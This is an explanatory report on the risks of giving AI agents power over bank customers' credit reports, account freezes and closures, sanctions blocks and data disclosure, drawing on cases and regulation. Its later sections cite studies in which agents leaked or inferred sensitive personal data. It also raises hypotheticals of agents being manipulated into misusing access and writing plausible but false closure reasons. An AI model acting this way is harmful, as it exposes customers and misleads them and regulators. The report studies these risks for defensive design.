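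However, the customer has to explain the problem. The Johnsons' letters said only that they had made all their payments on time and did not mention the unmatched cheque. Freedom Mortgage checked its account notes and payment history, saw that it had credited the May payment in June, and confirmed what it had reported. The Eighth Circuit ruled that this was enough, because a furnisher only has to investigate what the dispute notice describes.

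Robbin Ward's dispute was harder to settle from documents. His daughter had rented an apartment in his name, using copies of his driver's licence and social security card, and a debt collector reported the unpaid rent as his. He said he was a victim of identity theft, and a jury awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress. In July 2026 the Tenth Circuit reversed the verdict. It held that a customer must show that the information was inaccurate and that the company that reported it could objectively and readily verify the inaccuracy, whereas Ward's case depended on his credibility. The law firm Orrick (2026) counts four other federal appeals courts that apply the same standard.

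*Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026) defends such limits by arguing that bureaus and furnishers are not courts and cannot compel anyone to testify. They must still check dates, amounts and copying errors. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* that the statute requires deleting information that "cannot be verified", so doubt should favour the customer. The objection has force. *Ward* decides when a customer can win damages and leaves the duty to delete in place. If a bank designed its agent only to avoid losing lawsuits, the agent might confirm doubtful items that the law requires the bank to remove.

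Juries can still award large damages when a furnisher repeats a mistake it could have found in its own records. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Disputes* (Gansborg, 2026) describes a mortgage company that received 23 requests about the same account over 17 months. The borrower had caught up on the loan, but a duplicate entry still showed it in foreclosure. The company handled each request separately and kept answering as if the borrower had denied owning the account, although the dispute code indicated that the borrower was disputing its status. Some replies changed the status to current but left the foreclosure in place. The jury awarded $6,128 in compensation and $2.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $600,000.

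An agent that treats every form as a new task would make the same mistake 23 times. If it had access to the earlier requests, it could read them all in moments and might well do better than an overworked clerk. The bank would still need to decide what the agent may do with its conclusion. If the agent wrongly confirms an item, the customer's harm continues and the next dispute looks like a repeat. A wrong deletion deprives other lenders of true information, but the bank can usually certify the item as accurate and ask the bureau to restore it. A person should check confirmations more closely than deletions, as long as the bank also watches for people who dispute accurate debts in the hope that the agent will delete them.

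### How often complaints lead to a correction

Errors on credit reports are common. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study cited by NCLC, one consumer in five had a verified error, and one in twenty had an error serious enough to make credit more expensive or lead lenders to refuse it.

It is harder to establish how often the bureaus fix such errors. NCLC estimates that tens of millions of people a year send disputes to the bureaus, but the results are not public. The public figures cover complaints to the CFPB, which come from people who went on to contact the government, or from firms acting for them, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for all disputes.

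The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), published in December, covers complaints from January 2024 to June 2025. In about 52% of the complaints that the agency sent to the three bureaus, people reported a wrong item or a poor investigation and said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. By the end of the period, Experian reported giving relief, usually a change to the credit report, less often and closed more complaints for administrative reasons. In the most recent months, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond. The agency also found that bureaus had sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times each.

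ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, used the same complaint system to calculate how often each bureau resolved complaints in the customer's favour. Experian did so for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed to reform its dispute handling under a CFPB order in January 2025, showed no similar fall. ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. The timing and the contrast with Equifax fit that explanation, but TransUnion says it also changed how it handles complaints from third parties.

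The CFPB gives a more favourable total of 2.1 million complaints that the three bureaus closed with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.1 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2025, so this total and a rate below 1% at Experian can both be correct if almost all the relief came from Equifax and TransUnion. The agency also found that companies had been using different definitions of relief, so comparing bureaus with each other is less reliable than comparing one bureau with itself over time.

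Bureaus can have a low relief rate without leaving errors in place, because some complaints dispute accurate debts. Credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative items, file many such complaints, and the bureaus say these explain much of the volume. But ProPublica also describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. She had a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe it, and she sued after trying four times in nearly a year to correct her credit report. ProPublica (2026) later reported that TransUnion had settled with her soon after the first article, while Equifax and Experian were still contesting the case.

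Staffing may be part of the problem. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers answering disputes that covered 38 million line items, or more than 220,000 items per worker, according to ProPublica. At that rate nobody can read the evidence with much care, so it is mostly up to the furnisher to find errors. In its order against Equifax, the CFPB found that the bureau had accepted furnishers' answers even when they were illogical or contradicted a customer's documents (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*). A bank therefore cannot count on the bureau to notice that its AI agent has wrongly confirmed an item.

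### How long the harm lasts

The best evidence on how a bad credit record affects people comes from studies of those whose record improved on a fixed date, regardless of what they did. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) studied Americans who had been through bankruptcy. Bureaus remove a Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten. In Chapter 13 the debtor follows a repayment plan, while in Chapter 7 a court cancels most debts. The paper compared how the two groups' circumstances changed when only the Chapter 13 filers lost their bankruptcy flag. Their credit scores rose sharply, and their card balances and mortgage borrowing grew, but tax records showed an effect on employment and earnings of almost exactly zero.

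*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found that one additional year of negative credit information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by about $1,000 among Swedish pawnshop borrowers who had missed payments on other debts. The extra year also made them more likely to be self-employed and less likely to move. Swedish bureaus delete missed payments after three years, and a 2003 change in how they counted those years left some people with a bad record for longer than others, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

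The two results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of people. Chapter 13 is open only to people with a regular income, so many of the Americans probably had steady jobs, while Swedes who relied on pawnshops may have been looking for work more often. The American flags were also seven years old when they disappeared, and an employer may care little about a bankruptcy that old. Dobbie and colleagues argue that US employers have many other ways to judge an applicant, whereas lenders rely mainly on the credit report. A false default that an agent reported last month is recent, like the Swedish records, but employers are likely to treat it as they did the American flags. It could therefore affect employment, but this is much less certain than an effect on credit.

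In the American study, people could borrow more once the flag was removed, which is fairly encouraging. Much of the harm may therefore fall under the h × T part of the earlier formula, which the bank can reduce by acting quickly. In the earlier example, the bank corrected the report after 60 days, and the harm was an invented $20 a day. If the bank took two years, as Honda Finance did with some of its faults, the daily harm would add up to $14,600, about twice the total harm in that example, plus any residual harm.

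Both studies measured what happened when true information disappeared from the records of people who had already had financial trouble. A false late payment may do more damage to someone with a clean record, because a high score can drop further and the customer has no reason to check the report before applying for a loan.

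## Freezing and closing accounts

A frozen account causes trouble the same day, when a card is declined or a rent payment bounces, whereas a false default may go unnoticed until the customer applies for a loan. Stopping an account can be as simple as changing a status code in the bank's software. Suppose an agent has one tool that sets an account's status, with 1 for a temporary hold, 2 for a fraud freeze, 3 for a sanctions block and 4 for a closure. The calls would differ by only one digit, but the bank can lift a temporary hold immediately, needs the government's permission to lift a sanctions block, and cannot fully reverse a closure.

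### Four ways to stop an account

A temporary hold stops one deposit or payment, or all money leaving the account, until a set time passes or the bank releases the hold early. A US bank with good reason to doubt a deposited cheque can usually hold the money for up to seven business days. Since October 2024, a UK bank that reasonably suspects fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment until the fourth business day after the customer ordered it.

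A fraud freeze covers the whole account and has no end date. The bank can lift it in seconds but can take months to decide to do so. Some freezes also reject incoming payments, so wages go back to the employer.

A sanctions block stops all dealings in a person's property by government order, while a closure ends the contract between the bank and the customer.

| Action | Who can lift it | How fast | What may remain |
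|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold | The bank, or it lapses | Minutes to days | A late payment, a fee |
| Fraud freeze | The bank, often after the customer proves their identity | Hours to months | Missed rent and bills, returned wages |
| Sanctions block | The US Treasury | No fixed limit | The same as for a freeze, often for longer |
| Closure | Nobody, though the bank may open a new account | Days or weeks for a new account | A dead account number, lost payment instructions, perhaps a database entry |

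US banks can generally close an account without giving notice or a reason if the account agreement allows it. The bank returns the balance, often by cheque, which the customer then needs another account to deposit. Wages and benefits sent to the old account number bounce until the customer gives every payer a new one. The customer also loses online access to old statements, which a landlord or mortgage lender may want to see.

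### Fraud and account-screening databases

Banks share information about closed accounts, so a closure can make it harder for a customer to open an account elsewhere for years. In the US, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect reports of unpaid overdrafts and suspected fraud, and other banks consult them before opening an account. ChexSystems generally keeps an entry for five years. Both companies fall under the same federal law as the credit bureaus, so customers can dispute an entry much as they would dispute an error on a credit report. But many people only learn that these databases exist when a second bank turns them down.

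In the UK, banks and other firms file fraud markers with Cifas, a non-profit body that runs a shared fraud database. A marker generally lasts six years. Cifas requires members filing a marker to have clear evidence, strong enough that they could report the conduct to the police. A bank may reasonably want to close a customer's account on much weaker evidence.

Closing an account and reporting its holder to a fraud database should be separate tools with separate approvals. If one call does both, an agent that is fairly sure of fraud will also file an accusation that needs stronger proof than closing the account does. Reopening the account does not remove the database entry, so the bank has to get that corrected separately.

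### Why a bank cannot lift a sanctions block

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, lists people and companies whose property Americans must block. The duty also covers companies in which listed people together own half or more. The owner of blocked money keeps title to it, but nobody may move it without OFAC's permission. The bank must put the money in an interest-bearing account and report the block within ten business days.

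OFAC can license a particular payment or end the block by taking the person off the list. The bank can do neither, even if its staff are sure the customer is harmless. Releasing blocked money without a licence is a breach, and OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving that the bank knew it was breaking the rules.

Mistaken identity is much easier to fix before a bank blocks an account than afterwards. OFAC advises banks to compare the whole sanctions list entry with the customer's record, including full name, date of birth, nationality and address, and to call its hotline if several details still match. A matching name alone is poor evidence that the customer is the person on the list. TransUnion used to sell a sanctions check that compared only first and last names, and in 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because the check had flagged him.

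A customer who believes the bank blocked the money because it identified the wrong person must write to OFAC. In the request, the customer names the bank, the amount, the date and the parties, describes the transaction, and explains their interest in the money. OFAC may ask for more documents. If it agrees there was a mistake, it directs the bank to release the money. The regulation sets no deadline for OFAC to answer.

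The step that is hard to undo is therefore the block itself. Before that, an agent can usefully gather the details that distinguish a customer from a namesake on the list, and it can briefly hold a payment while a compliance officer reviews the comparison. There is little reason to let the agent impose the block, because no one at the bank could reverse a mistaken block alone.

### Banks that froze accounts in bulk

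Three US cases show what can happen when banks freeze accounts based on automated screening. The systems were filters that applied set criteria, not language models, so the cases are evidence about automation and how banks use its output. They don't show how often an AI agent would freeze the wrong account.

| | Wells Fargo | Bank of America | U.S. Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deposit that software flagged as suspicious | A customer's report of an unauthorised transaction that met any of three indicators | New criteria for suspected fraud |
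| Period | 2011 to October 2016 | September 2020 to June 2021 | From summer 2020 |
| Scale | Over 1 million customers | Over 100,000 cardholders | Tens of thousands of accounts |
| Duration | At least two weeks on average | Weeks, in some cases months | No average published |
| Redress | Over $160 million | Denied claims, a lump sum for further harm, individual review | $5.7 million |
| Status | Order ended January 2025 | One order ended June 2026, the other apparently still in force | CFPB order ended September 2025 |

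Wells Fargo used software to look for deposits that might be fraudulent. When it found one, the bank typically froze all of the customer's accounts, so the customer lost access to all their money, not only the suspect deposit. The freeze lasted until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money in them. The bank paid compensation of about $160 per customer, or roughly $11 a day for a two-week freeze, though the harm may have been much greater.

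According to the December 2022 order, the software flagged accounts for employees to review. The CFPB's announcement blamed a "faulty automated filter", but in the order the CFPB objected mainly to the severity of the bank's response. The order required Wells Fargo to hold the single deposit, or use some other restraint short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank had already changed its practice. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January that the order had terminated.

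A human approver would not have helped these customers much if the approver could only freeze everything or do nothing. An agent with only those two options has the same problem, so a bank that wants it to respond proportionately has to give it a tool for holding a single deposit.

#### Bank of America's unemployment cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards. Criminals stole from many of the cards. At first the bank investigated cardholders' reports of theft through steps such as comparing the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home, checking cash machine footage or contacting the cardholder. As reports surged in the summer of 2020, it replaced these investigations with a filter.

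From 28 September 2020, if a report met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that there had been no error, denied the claim and froze the account. People who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their money. The bank also stopped accepting new benefit payments into frozen accounts. According to the CFPB, some customers fell behind on phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

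The bank had some idea this would happen. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". It still used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports.

Lifting the freezes was even harder than reviewing them. In California, the bank generally sent customers to the state's unemployment agency to prove their identity again. In July 2020, the agency had around 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The bank was in touch with the agency every week or so that summer but did not tell it about the coming freezes. The bank's letters refusing claims did not mention the freezes either, and some customers never received a letter about the freeze. Customers could avoid going through the agency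 only if they complained of hardship through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, and the complaint reached the bank's executives.

Between 4 October and 2 December, a fault kept the bank from freezing the accounts that the filter had flagged. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of them on or about 17 December. By then a thief would have had up to ten weeks to empty an account, so the freeze could protect only the remaining money and any later payments. It also locked honest customers out of their accounts a week before Christmas.

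In March 2021 the bank kept using the same filter to pick accounts but replaced the freeze with a "block", which has nothing to do with sanctions. A blocked card did not work either, but the customer could prove their identity directly to the bank, and the bank would then release the card. This removed the worst bottleneck, but the CFPB does not report how much faster the new process was.

The bank also applied the filter retroactively to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, decided that there had been no error, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these decisions only for customers who asked.

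CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* puts the harm to customers at hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2022 order required the bank to pay the claims it had wrongly refused, plus a lump sum to customers for the effects of having their accounts frozen. Customers with evidence of larger losses could take their case to an independent administrator. The bank also paid penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks.

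The OCC has since ended its order, according to Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026), published in June. Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026) confirms that this was the order about unemployment cards. The CFPB's order is probably still in force. It runs until July 2027 unless the agency ends it sooner, and the agency's page on the case lists no termination. The order is also absent from *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a critical tally dated 13 July by three advocacy groups, Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund.

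While the order lasts, Bank of America may not freeze an unemployment card solely because of an automated fraud filter, and it must reasonably consider all relevant information when a customer reports an error. The order does not require a person to make the decision. An AI agent that read the transaction history, compared locations and messaged the cardholder would do much of the work the bank stopped doing in September 2020, at a low enough cost that the bank might be able to handle the volume. That is a good argument for using agents here, although they would not have helped cardholders reach the Californian agency by phone.

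#### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank had similar trouble with unemployment benefit cards. In summer 2020 it adopted new criteria for freezing cards but did not give eligible cardholders an adequate way to verify their identity and regain access promptly, according to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*. The OCC (2023) dates the deficient process from August 2020 to at least March 2021. Each regulator fined the bank $15 million. A law firm's summary, Hudson Cook's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*, puts the redress at $5.7 million. The CFPB terminated its order in September 2025, noting that the bank had paid the penalty and made redress payments, and waived any alleged non-compliance (CFPB, 2025).

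The main fault here was in the process for unfreezing accounts rather than in the decision to freeze them. Fraud teams tend to measure how many bad accounts they stop, so a bank that lets an agent freeze accounts should also track how many customers are waiting to have their accounts unfrozen, and for how long.

### Debanking and the opposite failure

Debanking means refusing or withdrawing banking services. Critics fear that banks exclude people for their politics, religion or unpopular but lawful trade, or for no discoverable reason. Law enforcement agencies and fraud victims complain instead that banks keep serving criminals. Bank of America has now paid for both failures. In October 2026 the US Treasury fined it $1.21 billion over alleged "widespread breakdowns in internal controls" against money laundering, according to Law360's *BofA Hit With $1.21B In AML, Sanctions Penalties*. The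 next day, *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work* (Azhar, Kannagi Basil and Schroeder, 2026) reported that the bank had reshuffled staff to deal with the problems.

That fine is more than five times the $225 million in penalties for the unemployment cards. The ratio is only a rough guide because the cases differ in many ways, and the bank also owed redress to customers in the unemployment card case. Still, a compliance department that compared the two would probably conclude that freezing too many accounts is safer than freezing too few, and an agent tuned to that department's preferences would have the same bias.

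#### The UK's notice rules

Public concern about account closures rose in the UK in 2023, after the private bank Coutts decided to close the politician Nigel Farage's accounts and its internal papers turned out to discuss his views. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed account closures that September and followed up a year later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The data that firms gave the FCA showed no accounts closed mainly because of a customer's political views in the year to June 2023, but the regulator wanted to check this further.

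HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 28 April 2026 and requires a bank to give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended payment account contract. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

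The 90 days' notice and the duty to explain apply only to contracts made on or after that date. Someone who opened an account in 2015 still gets two months' notice, and most customers will probably be under the older rule for years. An agent that prepares closures would need the contract date as well as the customer's name.

The exceptions are broad. The bank need not send this notice at all if:

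- it cannot complete the identity checks that money laundering law requires;
- immigration law requires it to close the account;
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime;
- the FCA, the Treasury or a Secretary of State requires the closure;
- it reasonably believes that the customer is probably committing an offence in supplying goods or services to others, and has used the account for this.

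If the customer has criminally harassed or threatened the bank's staff, or got the account by giving incorrect information, the bank must still send a notice with reasons, but it doesn't have to wait the 90 days. Any other legal duty overrides the notice rules where they conflict. For example, a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities may be unable to give its reasons without revealing the report.

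Under the exception for suspected serious crime, the customer gets neither 90 days' notice nor an explanation, and so loses the best chance to point out a mistake before the account is closed. An AI agent should therefore not classify a case this way on its own.

A language model can write a clear and specific explanation for almost any account closure, including one that a filter prompted for different reasons. If the agent writes the letter to the customer after the decision, the letter may give plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. It would be safer to record the grounds when the decision is made and draft the letter from that record, which the ombudsman could also check.

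These regulations cover ending a contract, while freezes fall under other law. UK payment rules require a bank that stops a card or similar means of payment to tell the customer why, unless that would be unlawful, and to restore it once the reasons no longer apply. The payment rules have no equivalent of the 90 days.

#### The US executive order

Executive Order 14331, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, defines politicised or unlawful debanking as restricting someone's accounts, loans or other services, or worsening their terms, because of their political or religious beliefs or because of lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. The order also makes it federal policy that banks should base such decisions on individual, objective and risk-based analysis. An agent that closed every account with any one industry code would fit poorly with that policy.

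The order mainly instructs regulators. They had 180 days to remove "reputation risk" (the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank) from their guidance and manuals, and 120 days to look for banks with past or present debanking policies and take action, which could include fines. The order gives customers no new right to sue. Unlike the UK's regulations, it sets no notice period and doesn't require banks to give reasons.

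The OCC announced in September 2025 that it would consider debanking when it assessed banks' licence applications and their records of serving local communities. In October it joined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in proposing a rule that would stop their examiners from penalising banks over reputation risk or pressing them to close accounts over a customer's politics, religion or lawful business.

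In December 2025 the OCC published preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries or required escalated review before serving them. The industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

Many people would recommend escalated review for a sensitive action by an AI agent. The OCC objected to applying it to customers because of their trade. A bank can avoid this problem by requiring the extra approval for every account closure, whatever the customer's trade. It may still vary the review based on evidence about a particular account, such as a series of deposits that don't fit the customer's business.

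### Why holds can be fast and closures slow

Requiring a person to approve every freeze beforehand would prevent some of the harm described above, but waiting for approval could give a thief time to empty the account, as in the earlier example. Stolen money may pass through several other accounts within the hour, and a victim who loses a month's income misses the rent just as a customer with a wrongly frozen account does. In the case of the unemployment cards, CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges both widespread identity theft and a significant number of criminals who claimed benefits and then filed false error reports to get more.

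An example with invented figures shows how much the length of a restriction matters. An agent flags 1,000 accounts. Thieves are active in 200 of them and could take $5,000 from each. The other 800 belong to customers whose activity is merely unusual, and each of these customers loses $40 per day without the account. A reviewer can always tell the two groups apart, but if the bank waits six hours for the review before restricting the accounts, 80% of the thieves will already have taken the money.

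| Policy | Stolen | Harm to honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review first, then freeze | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Freeze at once and release after 15 days on average | $0 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Hold at once and review within a day | $0 | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The third policy uses the same reviewers and the same number of reviews as the first, but the reviews come after the hold instead of before it. On these figures, an immediate one-day hold is better than reviewing first if just 1% of the flagged accounts are under attack, while a 15-day freeze is better only if about 13% are. An agent's suspicion may well be strong enough to justify the one-day hold but not the 15-day freeze.

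A bank can review every hold within a day only if it has enough staff. If reviewers can handle 50 accounts a day, the last customer waits 20 days and the average wait is 10.5 days, which raises the harm to honest customers to $336,000. Bank of America's filter had this problem on a far larger scale. A bank should therefore limit how many holds an agent may have open at once to the number that staff can review in time. Otherwise, it must either leave customers waiting or let holds lapse unreviewed, which would let some of the thieves through.

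A few cases are also much worse than the average of $40 a day suggests. A hold that may do no harm the day before payday may lead to someone losing their home if it falls on the day the rent is due. The agent can reduce this risk by stopping only the suspicious payment and letting wages in and established payments, such as rent and utilities, out. It should also tell the customer at once, using contact details that a thief is unlikely to have changed, and offer a way to prove their identity that does not depend on another organisation's phone line.

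Closing an account is less urgent than freezing it. Once a hold has stopped money from leaving, closing the account quickly protects nobody further, and waiting a week usually does the bank little harm. Any good reasons the bank has to end the relationship will still apply after a person has read the file. A mistaken closure also does harm that a quick correction cannot undo, such as the loss of the old account number. A closure therefore needs firm evidence and a human decision beforehand, even where a hold needs neither.

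A long freeze falls between a temporary hold and a closure. It may begin as a justified hold that nobody reviews. After a month, the customer is worse off than if the bank had closed the account, because a closure would at least have returned the money. At Wells Fargo, customers waited two weeks or more for their money, and then the bank closed their accounts. A bank should therefore require separate approval for each extension of a hold.

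## Disclosing customer data

Once a customer's personal data has reached someone outside the bank, the bank cannot reverse the disclosure the way it can lift a mistaken freeze, because it cannot make the recipient forget what they have seen. It can only limit the harm by trying to recall the message, asking the recipient to delete it, or warning the customer.

Recall features in common email systems generally work only within one organisation. A recipient who agrees to delete a file may well do so, but the bank cannot verify this, and a copy may remain in a backup. A breach notice lets customers protect themselves, for instance by asking credit bureaus to block new applications in their name, but it does not retrieve the data.

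The lasting harm depends on which data the agent disclosed. A bank can replace a card number within days, which makes the old one useless. A US Social Security number is very hard to change, and a date of birth can't be changed at all.

In September 2026 a senior Morgan Stanley banker in Hong Kong attached an internal list of deals to his weekly client update (AsiaOne, *Morgan Stanley Asia deals leaked in missent email attachment*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 deals that the bank was working on or monitoring (American Banker, *Morgan Stanley rushes to check fallout after deal list leak*, 2026). Butcher (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *Morgan Stanley's accidental email MD had been having a great year* that the banker had meant to send a more generic version and tried to retract the message. The leak was still widely discussed in Asian investment banking that week. The list concerned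 companies rather than consumers, and a person sent it, but an agent choosing between two similar files could make the same mistake.

### The wrong recipient

An agent can pick the wrong address from a contact list, reply to everyone on a thread, or use an address the customer stopped using years ago. Shared names, like those of Freedom Mortgage's 34 Samantha Johnsons, make these mistakes more likely.

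People often email data to the wrong recipient. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 1,744 reports of this in 2023. These made up 16% of all reported incidents and were the largest category, according to Beyond Encryption, an email security company. The ICO received another 539 in the first quarter of 2024. Misdirected emails were again the most common type among 61 breaches in *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA.

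*Finance sector most affected by GDPR data breaches* (Jones, 2025) reports that UK finance firms disclosed 2,175 incidents of all kinds between 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, more than any other sector. None of these figures comes with the number of messages sent, so we can't use them to calculate a human error rate to compare with an agent's, and an agent might well address emails more reliably than a tired clerk.

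The bank can reduce the risk of sending data to the wrong person by having ordinary software, rather than the model, fill in the address from the customer's record. It can also send a link to a page behind a login instead of an attachment. A stranger who receives the link learns that somebody banks there but does not see the balance, and the bank can disable the link. The disclosure then becomes irreversible when someone opens the document, rather than when the bank sends the message.

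### Too much for the right recipient

Suppose a landlord asks a bank, with the tenant's consent, to confirm the tenant's income. The bank's AI agent sends three months of statements, which also show payments to a clinic. An address check would not catch this disclosure because the agent sent the statements to the correct address.

Researchers usually analyse such cases using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

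*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, that had to email a hiring manager about job candidates. The manager was entitled only to hiring status and qualifications, but the agent included a background-check note about one candidate's 2017 misdemeanour. The instruction had asked for a "complete and precise" email that kept the source's wording. A bank could easily give its own agent a similar instruction.

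An agent can reveal a sensitive fact even when it leaves the fact out. In a pilot with 39 task sequences, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found some cases in which the agent omitted the protected fact but gave enough context for the recipient to infer it. Similarly, a deliberately vague letter about a closed account could hint at a suspicious activity report (SAR), whose existence the bank must keep secret.

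The agent may also infer sensitive information itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested six models on 1,000 tasks in which several tool results together supported a sensitive conclusion that the task did not require. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B saw the same evidence. GPT-5.4 completed the task without drawing the conclusion, while Qwen3-32B inferred someone's status in the justice system from a marker in the records and reported it. A filter that searches outgoing messages for card numbers would miss this kind of disclosure.

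### Outside tools and other agents

An agent can disclose customer data without writing to anyone. If it sends a customer's letter to an outside translation service, the data in the letter leaves the bank.

In 2026, an employee of Community Bank in Pennsylvania uploaded customer data to an AI application that the bank had not authorised. The data included names, social security numbers and dates of birth, according to CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors from the bank's parent company. The incident did not disrupt service, and the company expected no material effect on its finances, but it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

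In *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, Pape (2026) reports that the bank says it reached the vendor before a model could train on the data. Reaching the vendor by then was worthwhile because a vendor can delete a stored file far more easily than it can remove information from a trained model. But the data had already been on another company's computers.

Communication between agents can also expose customer data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents may carry information between settings that people would keep apart, and may share it with other agents. For example, an identity-checking company's agent might ask whether a date of birth matches, and the bank's agent might send the whole case file. A fixed form lets the bank decide in advance which fields to share, whereas free text between two agents could contain anything either of them has read.

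### How read access becomes disclosure

The danger comes from giving one agent both a tool that reads customer files and a tool that sends email. Reading alone changes nothing, and an agent with no sensitive data can't disclose any by email. If an agent can read the files of n customers and write to m outside recipients, there are n × m ways to send one customer's data to one recipient. With 200,000 customers and 5,000 business contacts, there are a billion combinations, nearly all of them improper. An agent restricted to one customer's file and that customer's own address has only one combination, though it could still send the customer an internal note by mistake.

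A bank that approves each tool separately will therefore underestimate the risk. It would do better to restrict whom an agent can write to based on what the agent has already read. For example, after opening a customer's file, the agent could write only to that customer or to colleagues on the case until the task ends.

An agent can leak customer data through channels that are easy to overlook. A web search sends the query to a search company, and a calendar invitation shows its notes to every guest. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, calendars and shared documents were among the more common destinations for leaked data. People may also manipulate an agent into misusing its access, and *FraudBench* (2026) points out that a banking agent can do little useful work without that access.

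### Confidentiality and breach deadlines

English common law has recognised a bank's duty of confidentiality since *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* in 1924. The bank had told a customer's employer about a cheque linked to a bookmaker, and the employer did not renew his employment contract. The Court of Appeal held that confidentiality was an implied term of the customer's contract with the bank. The bank could therefore owe damages for a loss caused by a breach, but damages would not have given the customer his job back.

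The court allowed exceptions where the law compels disclosure, the bank has a duty to the public to disclose, the bank's own interests require it, or the customer consents, even implicitly. An agent can often find a court order or a signed consent in the file. But public duty and the bank's interests are matters of judgement, and an agent could use them to justify almost any disclosure.

In the US, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 generally requires a bank to notify customers and let them opt out before it shares their non-public information with unaffiliated companies. Exceptions include sharing to process a payment or prevent fraud. Rules under the act also require financial institutions to protect customer information with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) argues that an employee's unauthorised transfer of customer data to an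 outside AI platform may breach these rules.

After a breach, several deadlines may apply at once:

| Rules | Whom the organisation must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data protection law | The regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| US state laws | Affected people and often a state authority | Typically 30 to 90 days after discovering or confirming it |
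| US securities rules, for listed companies | Investors, if the incident is material | Four business days after deciding that it is material |

UK and EU law also requires the organisation to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

Community Bank's parent company decided on 7 May that its incident was material and filed the notice on 11 May, two business days later. Many organisations are slower. Beyond Encryption analysed ICO figures and found that organisations reported 42% of incidents to the regulator after the 72-hour deadline.

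These deadlines start only once somebody notices or assesses the breach. If an agent attaches the wrong file and marks the task complete, nobody has a reason to look. The bank therefore needs a record of what each outgoing message contained and who received it, or it may not know whom to warn.

### When refusing is also an error

A bank that ignores a valid court order can be held in contempt, so an agent that refused every request for data would also cause legal trouble. The agent has to send everything the order covers and nothing else. An order for one account's statements from January to March does not cover April's statement or the customer's other accounts.

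Sharing between institutions is often voluntary. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions that meet certain conditions exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank can decline to take part, but a criminal it has identified may then continue at another bank.

Official requests can also be fake. Pape (2026) reported in *Revolut's breach began with a stolen government password* that a breach at the financial technology company Revolut began with a stolen government password and affected about 680 customers. The failed control was the queue for incoming legal requests, which every American bank also has. An agent could help by checking the documents it has gathered against the order's scope, but a person should confirm that the order is real, using contact details the bank already holds.

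### Can agents judge what a recipient should see?

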